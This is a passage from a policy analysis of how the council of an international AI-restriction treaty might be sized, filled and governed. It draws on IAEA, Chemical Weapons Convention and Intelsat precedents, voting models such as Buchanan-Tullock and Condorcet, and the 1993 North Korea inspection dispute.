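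States often vote in blocs, so the assumption that members block decisions independently is unrealistic. If fifteen members formed three blocs, each with a 5% chance of objecting, they would reach consensus 86% of the time instead of 46%.

Between June 2020 and June 2025, the IAEA's Board passed six resolutions criticising Iran over its nuclear obligations. Two or three of the 35 members voted against each one, so none would have passed if the Board had needed consensus. On average, about 7% of members objected, close to the hypothetical 5%. If each member had objected independently at that rate, about one resolution in eleven would have had no votes against it. In fact, Russia and China voted against all six, and without them four would have had no votes against.

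### The cost of deciding and the cost of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that requiring more votes for a decision adds time and bargaining, but means members less often have to live with decisions they opposed. They concluded that the best voting rule minimises the combined burden of bargaining and unwanted decisions. If bargaining took no time or effort, that rule would be unanimity.

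A simple version for a council of *n* members, where *k* votes are enough to decide, is

$$\text{total cost} = c\,k^2 + L\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

The first term is the cost of deciding, which grows roughly with the number of pairs who have to agree. The second is the loss *L* from an unwelcome decision, multiplied by the share of members whose consent is unnecessary. The total is lowest at

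$$k^* = \frac{L}{2cn}$$

With made-up values of *c* = 1 and *L* = 300, the total cost for a council of fifteen is lowest, at 200, when decisions require ten votes. A bare majority of eight would cost 204 and unanimity 225, so the choice of rule would make little difference. In a council of 35, a bare majority would cost 470 and unanimity 1,225, so a large council probably cannot give every member a veto.

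The best threshold also depends on what the council is deciding. If an unwelcome inspection harmed a member half as much (*L* = 150), the formula would give five votes out of fifteen, which is less than a majority. The chemical convention's red-light rule similarly lets 11 of 41 members ensure that an inspection goes ahead. An amendment that could ruin a country's AI industry might have an *L* of 450 or more, which would justify requiring all fifteen votes. A short breakout time raises *c*, because every hour of bargaining does more harm, and so favours lower thresholds.

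Later work applied this reasoning to international organisations. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that relies partly on conversations with language models, summarises two examples. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes predict that states with similar interests will accept lower thresholds. The political scientists Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton found that small organisations and those concerned with security are more likely to require unanimity. A council of the United States and China would be small, concerned with security and divided in its interests, so one would expect a consensus rule like the one in the November draft. Such a rule is easier to negotiate, but not necessarily better at stopping a training run.

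### Predictions about larger organisations

Political scientists have also asked how states change an organisation's design when more of them are involved. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, the opening article of a 2001 research project, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal assumed that governments design organisations deliberately to solve shared problems. They made three relevant predictions about how the number of states affects an organisation's design.

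- **Centralisation rises.** One office can replace many separate negotiations. It can also tell everyone who has broken the rules, so that a cheat faces consequences from more than its immediate victim.
- **Each state's control falls.** Members give up their vetoes because they gain more from stopping others from blocking decisions than they lose when a vote goes against them.
- **Flexibility falls.** Renegotiating with many parties is expensive. Commodity agreements among forty or so countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the seven large economies of the G7.

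An AI treaty with 190 parties would then have a strong secretariat, majority voting and rules that were hard to change. That rigidity would be a serious problem, because better algorithms might require a lower training cap every year. Koremenos and colleagues mention one solution, letting a central body adjust the terms without reopening the agreement. Both AI drafts do this for their technical rules.

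The project offers little evidence on how the number of members matters. Its closing article, *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001), reports only five tests of predictions about number across eight case studies, four of them favourable. Two cases supported the prediction about centralisation. The prediction about control failed its only test, on international aviation after the Second World War. Governments kept a rule that fares on major routes needed unanimous agreement even as more countries joined, because they associated air travel with sovereignty and national security. They are likely to associate AI with sovereignty and national security too.

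Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, read the same case studies less favourably and found "little confirmation" in them for the predictions about the number of members. They thought that one supposed example of centralisation, nineteenth-century states' trade talks with several partners at once, was a weak one at best. They also pointed out that aviation became less centralised as it gained members.

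Their own test covered 72 organisations as they stood in 2010. It distinguished delegation, which gives authority to an independent body such as a secretariat, from pooling, in which states give up their vetoes and accept binding majority decisions. Organisations with more members tended to have more of both, broadly as the 2001 project had predicted. Those that dealt with a wider range of policies delegated more but pooled less. An AI agreement would have a narrow task, which makes majority voting more likely on this pattern. But there are large exceptions, such as NATO, a military alliance that had 28 members at the time and scored zero on pooling.

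A large body can act without persuading every member. The International Maritime Organization, which sets safety rules for shipping, used to need two-thirds of its members to ratify its conventions, and this became harder as membership grew beyond the original shipping nations. Since 1972 it has routinely treated a state as having accepted a change unless the state objects by a deadline. Hooghe and Marks rank it in the top tenth of their sample for pooling, although its staff have little independent authority. An AI conference could use the same rule to lower the training cap, but one with 190 members would have to limit how much a single objection could block.

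None of this shows that larger councils are slower. Koremenos and colleagues assume that more actors slow negotiations down, but don't test it. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, measured the yearly growth in the number of decisions made by the main bodies of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. More majority voting led to more decisions in the long run, while more authority for the secretariat had no such effect on its own. This supports the case against vetoes. But the study measured the volume of decisions rather than their speed, and an organisation can pass hundreds of routine decisions a year and still take months over an urgent one. The waiting times in the table above are therefore still guesses.

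### Who carries out the inspections

Arms control offers a more direct test of the prediction about centralisation. Two countries that inspect each other need two sets of inspection rights, one in each direction. If each of *n* parties could inspect every other, the number would be

$$n(n-1)$$

If every party had the right to inspect every other, there would be 210 such rights among fifteen parties and 35,910 among 190. States would not use most of these rights, but they would still have to agree on procedures, visas and lists of acceptable inspectors. A common inspectorate would need only one arrangement with each party.

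The Uppsala University database described earlier fits this reasoning, since the parties to bilateral treaties almost always inspect each other. For multilateral treaties, *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that the parties themselves carry out 53% of the verification mechanisms, a body created by the treaty carries out 26%, and an existing outside body carries out 21%. International inspectorates are therefore much more common when a treaty has more parties, but even then states often prefer to use their own inspectors. The separate American and Chinese verification teams in the November draft are thus less unusual than they first appear.

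The difference is greatest when one state has challenged another's compliance. International bodies carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data (69%), but account for only 21% of all the mechanisms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. That would help if an inspector reported that a rival state had hidden 5,000 chips.

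According to Chennery and colleagues, inspectors from international bodies tend to get access to wider areas, while states that inspect each other focus on examining particular items closely. An AI agreement would need both, because inspectors would have to search large sites for undeclared chips and examine what individual servers were computing.

Bilateral treaties can protect each party's ability to monitor the other, which a larger AI agreement might not do. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interference with another party's satellites or other national technical means, and seven that prohibit concealment, all in bilateral treaties. The researchers suggest including such protections in a multilateral AI treaty, where they would be new. The United States and China could then keep watching each other even if a common inspectorate made most of the site visits.

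A few negotiations may explain much of this pattern, because the 99 mechanisms come from just 33 treaties by one team's count and 31 by the other's. The data also show what states agreed to, but not whether the inspections worked. More importantly, they cover the number of parties to a treaty rather than the number of council seats. Even a council of two can direct an international inspectorate, while a council of 35 can leave inspections to governments. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, and preparing an international inspectorate for later.

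### The risk of leaks

If each of *n* members has a probability *p* of leaking a report, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each member independently has a 2% chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% for two members, 26% for fifteen, 51% for 35 and 98% for 190. With four reports a year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be 15% for two members, 70% for fifteen and 94% for 35. Majority voting does not reduce this risk, because members who lose the vote have still read the report.

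The IAEA offers a partial test of whether a council can keep reports confidential. The agency restricts the circulation of its regular reports on Iran until the Board agrees to publish them, but journalists usually obtain them within hours. In November 2011 it circulated a report with a detailed annex on suspected nuclear weapons research, and the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, put a copy online the same day. In May 2025 news agencies quoted from two new reports more than a week before the Board met to discuss them.

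The agency sends these reports to all of its roughly 180 member states, not just the 35 on the Board, so the leaks are weak evidence that 35 governments cannot keep a secret. If 19 out of 20 reports leaked, the formula would imply a *p* of about 8% with 35 recipients, but less than 2% with 180. The leaks could also come from the agency's own staff. The record is therefore a better argument against sending reports to a full conference than against sending them to a council of 35.

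Governments also leak some reports on purpose. A government that wants pressure on Iran benefits when newspapers publish the findings, and it probably worries less about leaking a report on uranium stocks than one that would help others build a weapon. The published reports also leave out most of the inspectors' raw data. A council might therefore keep the details of a training method secret more reliably than we would expect from the IAEA's record, though a leak of those details would do more damage.

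The independence assumption fails here too. On a council of two, each government knows that if it did not leak a report, the other government or the staff probably did. A leaker among 35 members is much harder to identify, so *p* may rise with the size of the council. But a small council can still be more likely to leak if each government shows reports to many officials. If each official who sees a report has a 0.2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 55% for two governments with 200 readers each and 50% for 35 governments with ten readers each. The November draft could easily create 200 readers per government, because it requires everything to go to both powers' verification teams.

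Limiting access may therefore work better than cutting seats. A council of 35 could let a panel of five examine the sensitive evidence and give the rest a short summary. If each member with access had a 2% chance of leaking the evidence, the risk of a leak would fall from 51% to about 10%. The other 30 members would have to trust the panel's account.

### The quality of judgment

The best-known argument for a larger council is the jury theorem published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. Suppose the council has to decide whether a training run broke the cap, and each member has a probability *q* of being right. If an odd number of members vote, the probability that the majority is right is

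$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

If each member has a 60% chance of being right (*q* = 60%), a majority of fifteen is right about 79% of the time, a majority of 35 about 89%, and a majority of a 191-member conference over 99% (an odd number avoids ties). A council of two that needs consensus would find a violation only 36% of the time, because both members must recognise it, but it would wrongly accuse an innocent party only 16% of the time.

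The theorem requires that the question has a right answer, that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, that members make their mistakes independently, and that they vote for what they believe. The question of whether a run exceeded the cap meets the first condition, but whether a government should have known about its company's hidden cluster is more open to interpretation.

The second condition is also doubtful, because many governments have few AI experts and a violator would try to deceive them. If *q* fell to 40%, adding members would make the council less accurate. A majority vote would be right 21% of the time in a council of 15 and 11% of the time in a council of 35.

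Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet, since every member would read the same inspection report and many would rely on an ally's intelligence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories both drew heavily on one defector, whom German intelligence had questioned. Their agreement was weak evidence that he was right. If *q* were 60% and 35 council members each followed one of three intelligence services, in groups of about equal size, the majority would be right only 65% of the time, the same as a jury of three.

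Voting by alliance violates the last condition. A member that always votes with its ally adds nothing to the council's knowledge, however good its own experts are.

Better analysis could improve decisions more than extra seats. Three independent teams of experts, each right 90% of the time, would have a correct majority about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the 35 less reliable members. Condorcet's argument therefore supports having several sources of evidence more strongly than having many voting governments. The November draft comes close to this three-team arrangement with its American, Chinese and international teams, provided they do not copy each other's work, but its council could still refuse to act on what all three found.

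### Acceptance by states without a seat

Expanding the council from two members to fifteen would still leave out 175 of the 190 parties, and a council of 35 would leave out 155. Rotation lets more of them serve. In the September draft, ten elected members serve two-year terms, so if 185 states shared those seats equally, each would serve once every 37 years. With thirty elected seats, each would serve about once every 12 years. Officials in a country that served only once every 37 years would have little reason to think of the council as partly theirs.

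It is less clear that a larger membership makes an organisation seem more legitimate. Forethought summarises a survey in which people working at international organisations rated regional organisations as more legitimate than global ones and better at solving problems. They thought that consensus rules made problem-solving worse. Regional organisations may have rated higher because neighbouring countries have more in common, and the survey asked insiders rather than governments without a seat. Still, the result does not support the idea that adding members automatically earns trust.

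Keeping difficult states out of an agreement does not solve the problem either. The 2001 project expected that when cheating was tempting, states would restrict membership to those they could rely on, but all three case studies that tested this contradicted it. Koremenos and colleagues illustrate one reason with German factories that pollute a river flowing into the Netherlands. The Dutch gain nothing from an agreement that leaves Germany out. Similarly, an AI agreement needs every country that could carry out a dangerous training run to take part, including those the others trust least.

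A council seat is one way to persuade such a country to join, but it carries risks because it gives the country access to information and possibly a veto. The agreement could reduce these risks by offering a seat without a veto, or a vote without access to the raw evidence. A government with a serious AI industry might consider a vote without the evidence too little in return for opening its data centres.

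## Who should hold the seats, and how should votes count?

Treaties have filled their councils in four main ways: by naming permanent members, by choosing the most technically advanced states, by regional election, and by favouring states with large industries. Each rule would put a different group of governments in charge of an AI agreement.

### Four ways to fill a council

The September draft gives permanent seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Naming members is simple because nobody has to measure anything. But this list includes Russia, which has no AI developer near the frontier, and omits Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which are all vital to making advanced chips and would have to win elections for a seat. A list of names also becomes outdated, because the states on it rarely agree to leave.

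The IAEA's statute uses a criterion instead. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight geographical areas has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that area. Wasil and colleagues count 13 members chosen this way.

Suppose an AI council used the same formula and decided that the ten most advanced states were the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. These states would cover four of the eight areas, so the council would add one state each from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific, perhaps Brazil, Russia, South Africa and Singapore, for a total of 14 seats. India would get no seat because Israel and the Emirates already represent its area, and the Netherlands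 would miss out for a similar reason.

The United States and China would head most versions of this list, but the other places depend on what the council measures.

| Measure | States likely to rank high | Notable states likely to rank low |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models | United States, China, then France, Canada and South Korea at a distance | Netherlands, Gulf states |
| Production of advanced chips, including memory and manufacturing equipment | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Japan, Netherlands, Germany, China | United Kingdom, France, Canada, India, Gulf states |
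| Data centre capacity | United States, China, then Japan, India, Gulf states and the larger European countries | Most of Africa and Latin America |

Ownership complicates the first and third measures. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company, and American firms supply many of the chips in the Gulf. Counting by location instead of ownership would favour Britain and the Emirates at the expense of the United States.

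Governments had much the same argument about seats on the IAEA Board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition, describes the twelve-state working group that negotiated the agency's statute in 1956. The first draft gave five seats to the most important contributors of technical help and nuclear material, five to other leading producers, and six to members elected by the General Conference. Burma feared a monopoly, and Denmark objected to dividing nations into groups of unequal status. Egypt argued that any country claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Belgium, then a major uranium producer, replied that there would be no agency without the producers, so they had a right to seats.

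The Netherlands and South Korea could make almost the same argument as Belgium. But a supplier's importance can fade. The 1956 statute reserved two seats for uranium producers, while the current one reserves none for them. A treaty that reserved seats for today's chip makers would need a way to end that reservation.

The criterion has not made the Board easy to change, either. When China joined the agency in 1984, members created a tenth place for the most advanced states rather than remove one of the nine already there, and the amendment did not enter into force until 1990. In the 1990s, an IAEA working group considered adding two more such places, but only five delegations supported the idea. A later proposal to the General Conference would have abolished the category and spread its seats among the eight areas, but the category remains. Members did agree in 1999 to enlarge the Board, but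 Mayhew notes that the amendment had still not taken effect in 2026.

For AI, the criterion would also reward states for advancing a technology that the treaty is meant to hold back. A government just outside the top ten could win a seat by building more data centres. Counting only chips declared to the inspectors would at least discourage states from hiding chips.

Regional election avoids ranking states by technology. The IAEA's General Conference elects 22 members, and most of these seats are reserved for particular areas. Latin America has five seats. The Far East, where most advanced chips are made, has one and can compete for another that it shares. An elected member cannot serve two terms in a row in the same category. This spreads the seats among more countries, but a country would lose its seat just as its officials had learned to read inspection reports. Member states that belong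 to none of the eight areas cannot be elected.

The September draft leaves the regional distribution of its ten elected seats to an unwritten annex. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the IAEA's "most advanced" clause as the precedent for these seats. But that clause governs the seats the IAEA's Board fills itself, so under the draft a major chip producer could lose an elected seat to any neighbour with more support from the voting states.

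The chemical convention allocates council seats by region and industry. Of the 41 seats, 40 are divided among five regional groups and one rotates between Asia and Latin America. Within each group, some seats go as a rule to the states with the most significant chemical industries: three of nine in Africa, four of nine in Asia, one of five in Eastern Europe, three of seven in Latin America and the Caribbean, and five of ten in the Western group. That makes 16 industry seats. None is permanent, and Russia lost its bid for re-election to the council in November 2023.

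Under the same formula, China, Japan, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would compete for Asia's four industry seats. The United States would compete with Western Europe and Canada for five seats and would almost certainly win one. The formula seems to suit AI because it gives weight to industry in every region. But the convention ranks chemical industries by published data, while both AI drafts would put the best data on chips in a confidential register. States would either have to rank one another on rougher public estimates or let the secretariat announce a ranking that nobody could check.

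### Taiwan

None of these rules works for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. China claims the island, and most governments do not recognise it as a state. If Taiwan signed the treaty as a state, China would probably refuse to join.

The September draft and Scher and colleagues both suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects the island's nuclear sites under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. The government in Taipei signed the NPT in 1968, as the Republic of China, and ratified it in 1970, although both drafts describe Taiwan as following the treaty without having signed it. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA in 1971, after the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing, but inspections continued under the three-way agreement. American pressure also mattered. In the 1970s and again in 1988, the United States made Taiwan stop work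 that might have led to a bomb.

The IAEA precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without anyone settling its status, but it is less helpful on who should make the decisions. Taiwan had a few nuclear power stations, and the IAEA Board's decisions rarely threatened its economy. An AI council might decide how many chips Taiwan's largest company could sell, and China would have a seat on that council while Taiwan would not.

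Both drafts also allow only parties to own or operate AI chips, or chip factories, that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Read literally, this rule would require Taiwan to give up its main industry if it were not a party, so the special arrangement would need an exemption. The November draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any monitored training run. If applied in Taiwan, that requirement would give officials from Beijing a veto over the island's AI research. The arrangement could let the technical body's own staff approve training runs there instead, but neither draft discusses this.

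Another option is to admit members without recognizing them as states. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", which lets it vote and bring complaints alongside China. China might accept the same status for Taiwan in an AI agreement, though that agreement, unlike trade rules, would have to cover who may inspect whose laboratories.

### Ways of counting votes

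*International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, lists the choice between consensus and simple majority voting as an open question. In the decades after the Second World War, about 45% of international organisations used equal votes and majorities, 35% required unanimity, and 20% gave some members more votes than others, according to Forethought's overview of voting structures.

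Weighted voting is most common in development banks and in organisations that manage trade in a commodity, such as coffee or tin. These bodies have narrow tasks and an obvious basis for the weights, such as money paid in or goods exported. Powerful states join more readily when their votes reflect their size, but according to the overview's summary of the theory, weaker states then face a greater risk of exploitation and compliance tends to be lower.

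A share of the votes can be a poor guide to power. If a decision needs a share *q* of all votes, a member holding a share *w* can decide alone or block alone when

$$w \ge q \quad \text{(decides alone)}, \qquad w > 1-q \quad \text{(blocks alone)}$$

At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the biggest decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, which makes it the only member with a veto. Under a simple majority rule, a member with 52% of the votes could decide every vote alone.

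A double majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. In the Council of the European Union, most laws need 55% of the member states, and those states must contain 65% of the EU's population. This prevents many small states from overruling the large ones, and a few large states from overruling the rest. Each extra condition also creates another way to block a proposal. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining of the deep ocean floor, sorts its council into groups of states with different interests and requires a majority in each for some decisions. Forethought reports that the United States still stayed out because it did not get weighted voting.

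### Intelsat as a model

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites, used weighted voting alongside an assembly of equal states. According to the overview, the United States could have built the network alone but gave up some control to gain the goodwill that came with an international project.

At first each member's votes matched its share of the investment, and the American share was 61%. Important decisions needed the support of the United States plus members with another 12.5% of the votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days without agreement, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the United States could meet without any European votes.

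A permanent agreement replaced these rules in 1973. In the Assembly of Parties, every government had one vote, and substantive decisions needed a two-thirds majority. The Board of Governors ran the system, and each governor's votes depended on investment, which followed how much each country used the satellites. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with at least two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. A governor with 40% could therefore prevent a two-thirds majority, but couldn't block a decision that all but three governors supported.

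Intelsat tied votes to use of its satellites, so as other countries used them more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s without a treaty amendment. The IAEA's members, by contrast, have spent decades arguing over the makeup of their Board.

But the Soviet Union did not join in those years. It had little international telephone traffic, so it would have had very few votes. In 1971 it and its allies founded a rival network, Intersputnik. Having two satellite networks did no harm, but two blocs training AI models in competition would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement.

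Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", where AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The members would build AGI together and ban frontier training elsewhere. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The proposal leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. The note presents this as a best guess that is probably wrong in its details.

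The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or choosing the goals it is trained to follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

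Companies could buy equity but not vote, and this could have an odd effect. If companies bought the whole 23% and the treaty counted only the equity that carries votes, the American share would be

$$\frac{52}{100-23} \approx 67.5\%$$

The United States would then meet the two-thirds threshold alone, and only the founders' count would restrain it. A treaty that copied this scheme would have to specify whether shares without votes count towards the total.

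The proposal would give founders technical controls as well as votes. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, so a government would have less reason to worry about being outvoted. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders.

Intelsat is a weaker model for an agreement that restricts AI than for a project that builds it. Its members shared the costs and profits of a business, so it was natural for the biggest customer to have the most votes. An AI treaty might similarly base votes on computing capacity, but this would give the states that most need inspecting the most control over inspections. Forethought's list of major decisions does not include inspections, because it was written for a different purpose. If a verification treaty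 adopted the same list, the United States could decide alone whether to allow inspections on its own territory.

### One dispute under seven rules

Suppose a council of fifteen receives a request to inspect an undeclared data centre in the United States. Members' votes are weighted by their computing capacity, using invented figures for this example. China, with 20% of the total weight, and eight smaller members, with 14% together, vote for the inspection. The United States, with 50%, and three allies, with 9% together, vote against. Two members, with 7% together, abstain.

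| Rule | If the United States votes | If it may not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all members | Approved, 9 of 15 | Approved, 9 of 14 |
| Two-thirds of all members | Rejected, 9 of 15 | Rejected, 9 of 14 |
| Majority by capacity | Rejected, 34% | Approved, 68% |
| Double majority, by members and by capacity | Rejected | Approved |
| Intelsat's board rule (1973) | Rejected | Approved, 68% |
| Majority of members, with vetoes for the United States and China | Rejected | Approved |
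| Red-light rule, three-quarters needed to stop the inspection | Goes ahead, 4 against | Goes ahead, 3 against |

The evidence and the members' opinions are the same in every row. Details as small as how abstentions are counted can also change the result. If the two-thirds rule ignored abstentions, the nine yes votes would be 69% of the 13 cast, and the inspection would go ahead.

In four of the seven rows, the result depends on whether the accused state may vote. Most legal systems hold that nobody should judge their own case. The chemical convention applies this principle to challenge inspections. The UN Charter applies it to some attempts to settle disputes peacefully, but not to sanctions or military action. The voting rules in the IAEA statute's article on the Board do not exclude the accused state, and neither do the rules for the two councils in the AI drafts.

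Two arguments support letting an accused member vote. If members lost their vote when accused, a hostile majority could accuse one to remove its vote at a critical moment. States may also refuse to join a body that can condemn them without giving them a say. The treaty could reduce the first risk by suspending the member's vote only on the accusation itself, and the second by guaranteeing the accused a hearing and access to the evidence. Neither safeguard would fully satisfy a government that expected most of the council to be against it.

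Excluding the accused state from the vote does not stop its allies from voting to protect it. Suppose the imagined data centre were instead in one of the three American allies, which has 4% of the capacity, and that ally were excluded. The United States could then vote, and only about 35% of the remaining weight would support the inspection. If the United States had a veto, it could block the inspection by itself. Excluding the accused therefore works best when votes are equal or when the accused is a great power.

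AI also makes it harder to say which state is the accused. If an American company is suspected of carrying out a prohibited training run in the Emirates, both governments have an interest in the result. A treaty could exclude the state hosting the site, the company's home state, or both from voting on the case, but negotiators should decide which before a case arises.

The November draft cannot bar its two original members from voting on their own cases, because if the United States could not vote on an inspection of its own data centre, China would decide alone. A council of two is better suited to accusations that the two countries bring against others, where at least neither would be judging itself.

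### Diplomats, experts and companies

Governments also have to decide whom to send. Diplomats know how to bargain and can speak for their governments, but few of them can tell whether a traffic recording shows joint training. Engineers might agree on that more easily. Forethought's overview notes that the international technical unions of the nineteenth century, such as those for post and telegraphs, moved to majority voting early, partly because their delegates were experts, who accepted defeat in a vote more readily than diplomats did.

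Those unions dealt with questions that rarely threatened anyone's security. An AI council would have to decide whether to accuse a nuclear power of violating the agreement, and an expert without political instructions could not commit a government to the consequences. According to Wasil and colleagues, the START commissions brought technical specialists together with diplomats and military officials, in delegations that met in private and decided by consensus.

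A cleaner solution is to give each group its own question. A panel of experts could determine how large a run was and how confident they are, and the council could decide how to respond but not change the panel's figures. Forethought similarly suggests letting an expert committee decide, if necessary, when its project has reached AGI. The council could still refuse to act on a finding it disliked, but it would have to do so openly.

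Independent experts would be hard to find, because most people who have trained a large model work, or used to work, for the companies under inspection. The IAEA's statute forbids staff to take instructions from outside the agency and makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main criteria for hiring, ahead of geographical balance. An AI panel would need stricter rules, such as a ban on holding shares in AI companies and a waiting period before members could return to one.

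Companies might want seats of their own. They run the data centres and would know whether a proposed inspection method would crash a training run. There are precedents. At Intelsat, a private company, Comsat, cast the American votes on the board. In the International Labour Organization, which sets labour standards, employers and workers vote alongside governments.

Forethought would keep companies off the board of its proposed project to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. That argument is even stronger for a council that orders inspections, since a company would be voting on inspections of itself and its competitors. Most of the leading developers are American, so company seats would also give the United States extra votes in practice. An advisory committee of company representatives could give the council most of the knowledge that company members would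 bring. Committee members should not see inspection reports, because each company could learn from them how its rivals train their models.

### Should the great powers have special rights?

The argument for giving the United States and China more power than other members is that an AI agreement needs both countries, and neither will join one that goes against its interests. Scher and colleagues expect the two to have outsized influence whatever the formal rules are. Equal votes might then do harm. If 150 states with few chips voted to inspect an American site and the United States refused, the agreement would lose authority without getting the inspection. Forethought similarly justifies giving the United States 52% of the votes by arguing that the likely alternative is that the United States develops AGI without anyone else's consent.

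However, the states with the most chips could break the agreement fastest, and special rights would make them the hardest to inspect. A treaty that granted those rights would mainly police countries that were never likely to build a dangerous model. India's delegate raised a related concern in 1956, warning that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. Smaller states that feel this way may join late or do only what is required of them.

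Privilege for the two great powers is less dangerous than it looks, because they would watch each other anyway, with satellites and spies as well as inspectors. But this mutual monitoring offers no protection if both want to break the same rule, or if each agrees to overlook the other's violations.

The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives them neither permanent seats nor vetoes, and each has one of the 35 votes on the IAEA Board. This is further reason to doubt that great powers will not join without a veto. These examples are limited, though, because neither arrangement required them to give up a technology that they thought would determine the balance of power over the next century. By the 1990s, chemical weapons had little military value for them. As nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, they do not have to accept IAEA inspections of all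 their nuclear activities, and they can veto sanctions in the Security Council.

Some privileges also do more harm than others. A permanent seat guarantees a government a voice and access to information. Extra votes give it more influence over decisions, and a veto over inspections lets it block inspections of its own sites. A treaty could offer the United States and China permanent seats, and even a veto over amendments, while denying them any vote on inspections of their own sites. They might not accept this, but they would be giving up less than under full equality.

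Smaller states also have some bargaining power, because an agreement would need the cooperation of more than two countries. Forethought suggests that other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, and lists threats they could make, such as withholding the machines used to make advanced chips. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could use the same leverage to demand seats or a double majority in a verification treaty.

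They could also demand an expiry date. Intelsat's first rules were only interim, and the talks on replacing them gave the other members a chance to negotiate the cap on American votes. Forethought's draft treaty copies the idea and calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. A fixed number of years would make more sense for an agreement meant to stop anyone from reaching AGI. The old rules should also lapse on that date unless members renew them, since otherwise the privileged states could keep their advantages by refusing to negotiate.

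## Can a body that decides in secret be believed by those outside it?

Most parties to an AI agreement will have no seat on its council and will receive its decisions without having heard the argument. The council can close its meetings, and it can withhold its votes and reasons so that outsiders do not know which governments supported a finding or why. It can also rely on evidence from members' intelligence services that those members refuse to show anyone else.

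A council does not have to keep its discussions, votes and intelligence all secret. The IAEA Board, for example, discusses Iran in private, but outsiders know how its members voted. Intelligence is the hardest of the three to disclose. Publishing a vote does little harm, and a council can release its minutes after a few years, but publishing an intercepted message may permanently end the interception. Rules that protect data taken from an inspected state do not help, because the secrets here belong to the accusing state.

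Outsiders can still learn something from a finding whose basis they cannot see. Suppose a government thinks at first that a violation has probability *π*. It expects the council to recognise a real violation with probability *a*, and to accuse an innocent party with probability *b*. After hearing that the council has found a violation, it should put the probability of a real one at

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)\,b}$$

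When a council decides in secret, outside governments have to guess how often it would accuse an innocent state. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has broken the agreement, and that the council would accuse the state 80% of the time if it were guilty and 5% of the time if it were innocent. If the council then accuses the state, the government should put the chance of a violation at 87%. A government that suspects the members of voting by alliance might replace the 5% with 40%, which lowers the result to 46%. If it thinks the council would accuse guilty and innocent states equally often, it should ignore the finding.

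### North Korea in 1993

The IAEA's dispute with North Korea shows how a council can judge a state partly on secret intelligence. North Korea's safeguards agreement, which required it to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors, took effect in April 1992. A month later, North Korea declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and by July the results did not match the declaration.

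Hans Blix, the agency's director-general, later told the Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves that did not match (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared and waste it had not shown. The samples also suggested that it had separated plutonium more than once, but they could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

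The inspectors looked for the waste because it is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992 North Korea let two officials visit a building near the separation plant, where they saw a single storey containing some military equipment. Another government gave the agency satellite pictures taken during construction, which showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Further pictures showed that somebody had covered another site with earth, erased the road to it and planted trees and shrubs. That site's layout closely resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that the agency already knew.

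Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. When this failed, he formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. The agency had never used that procedure at an undeclared site.

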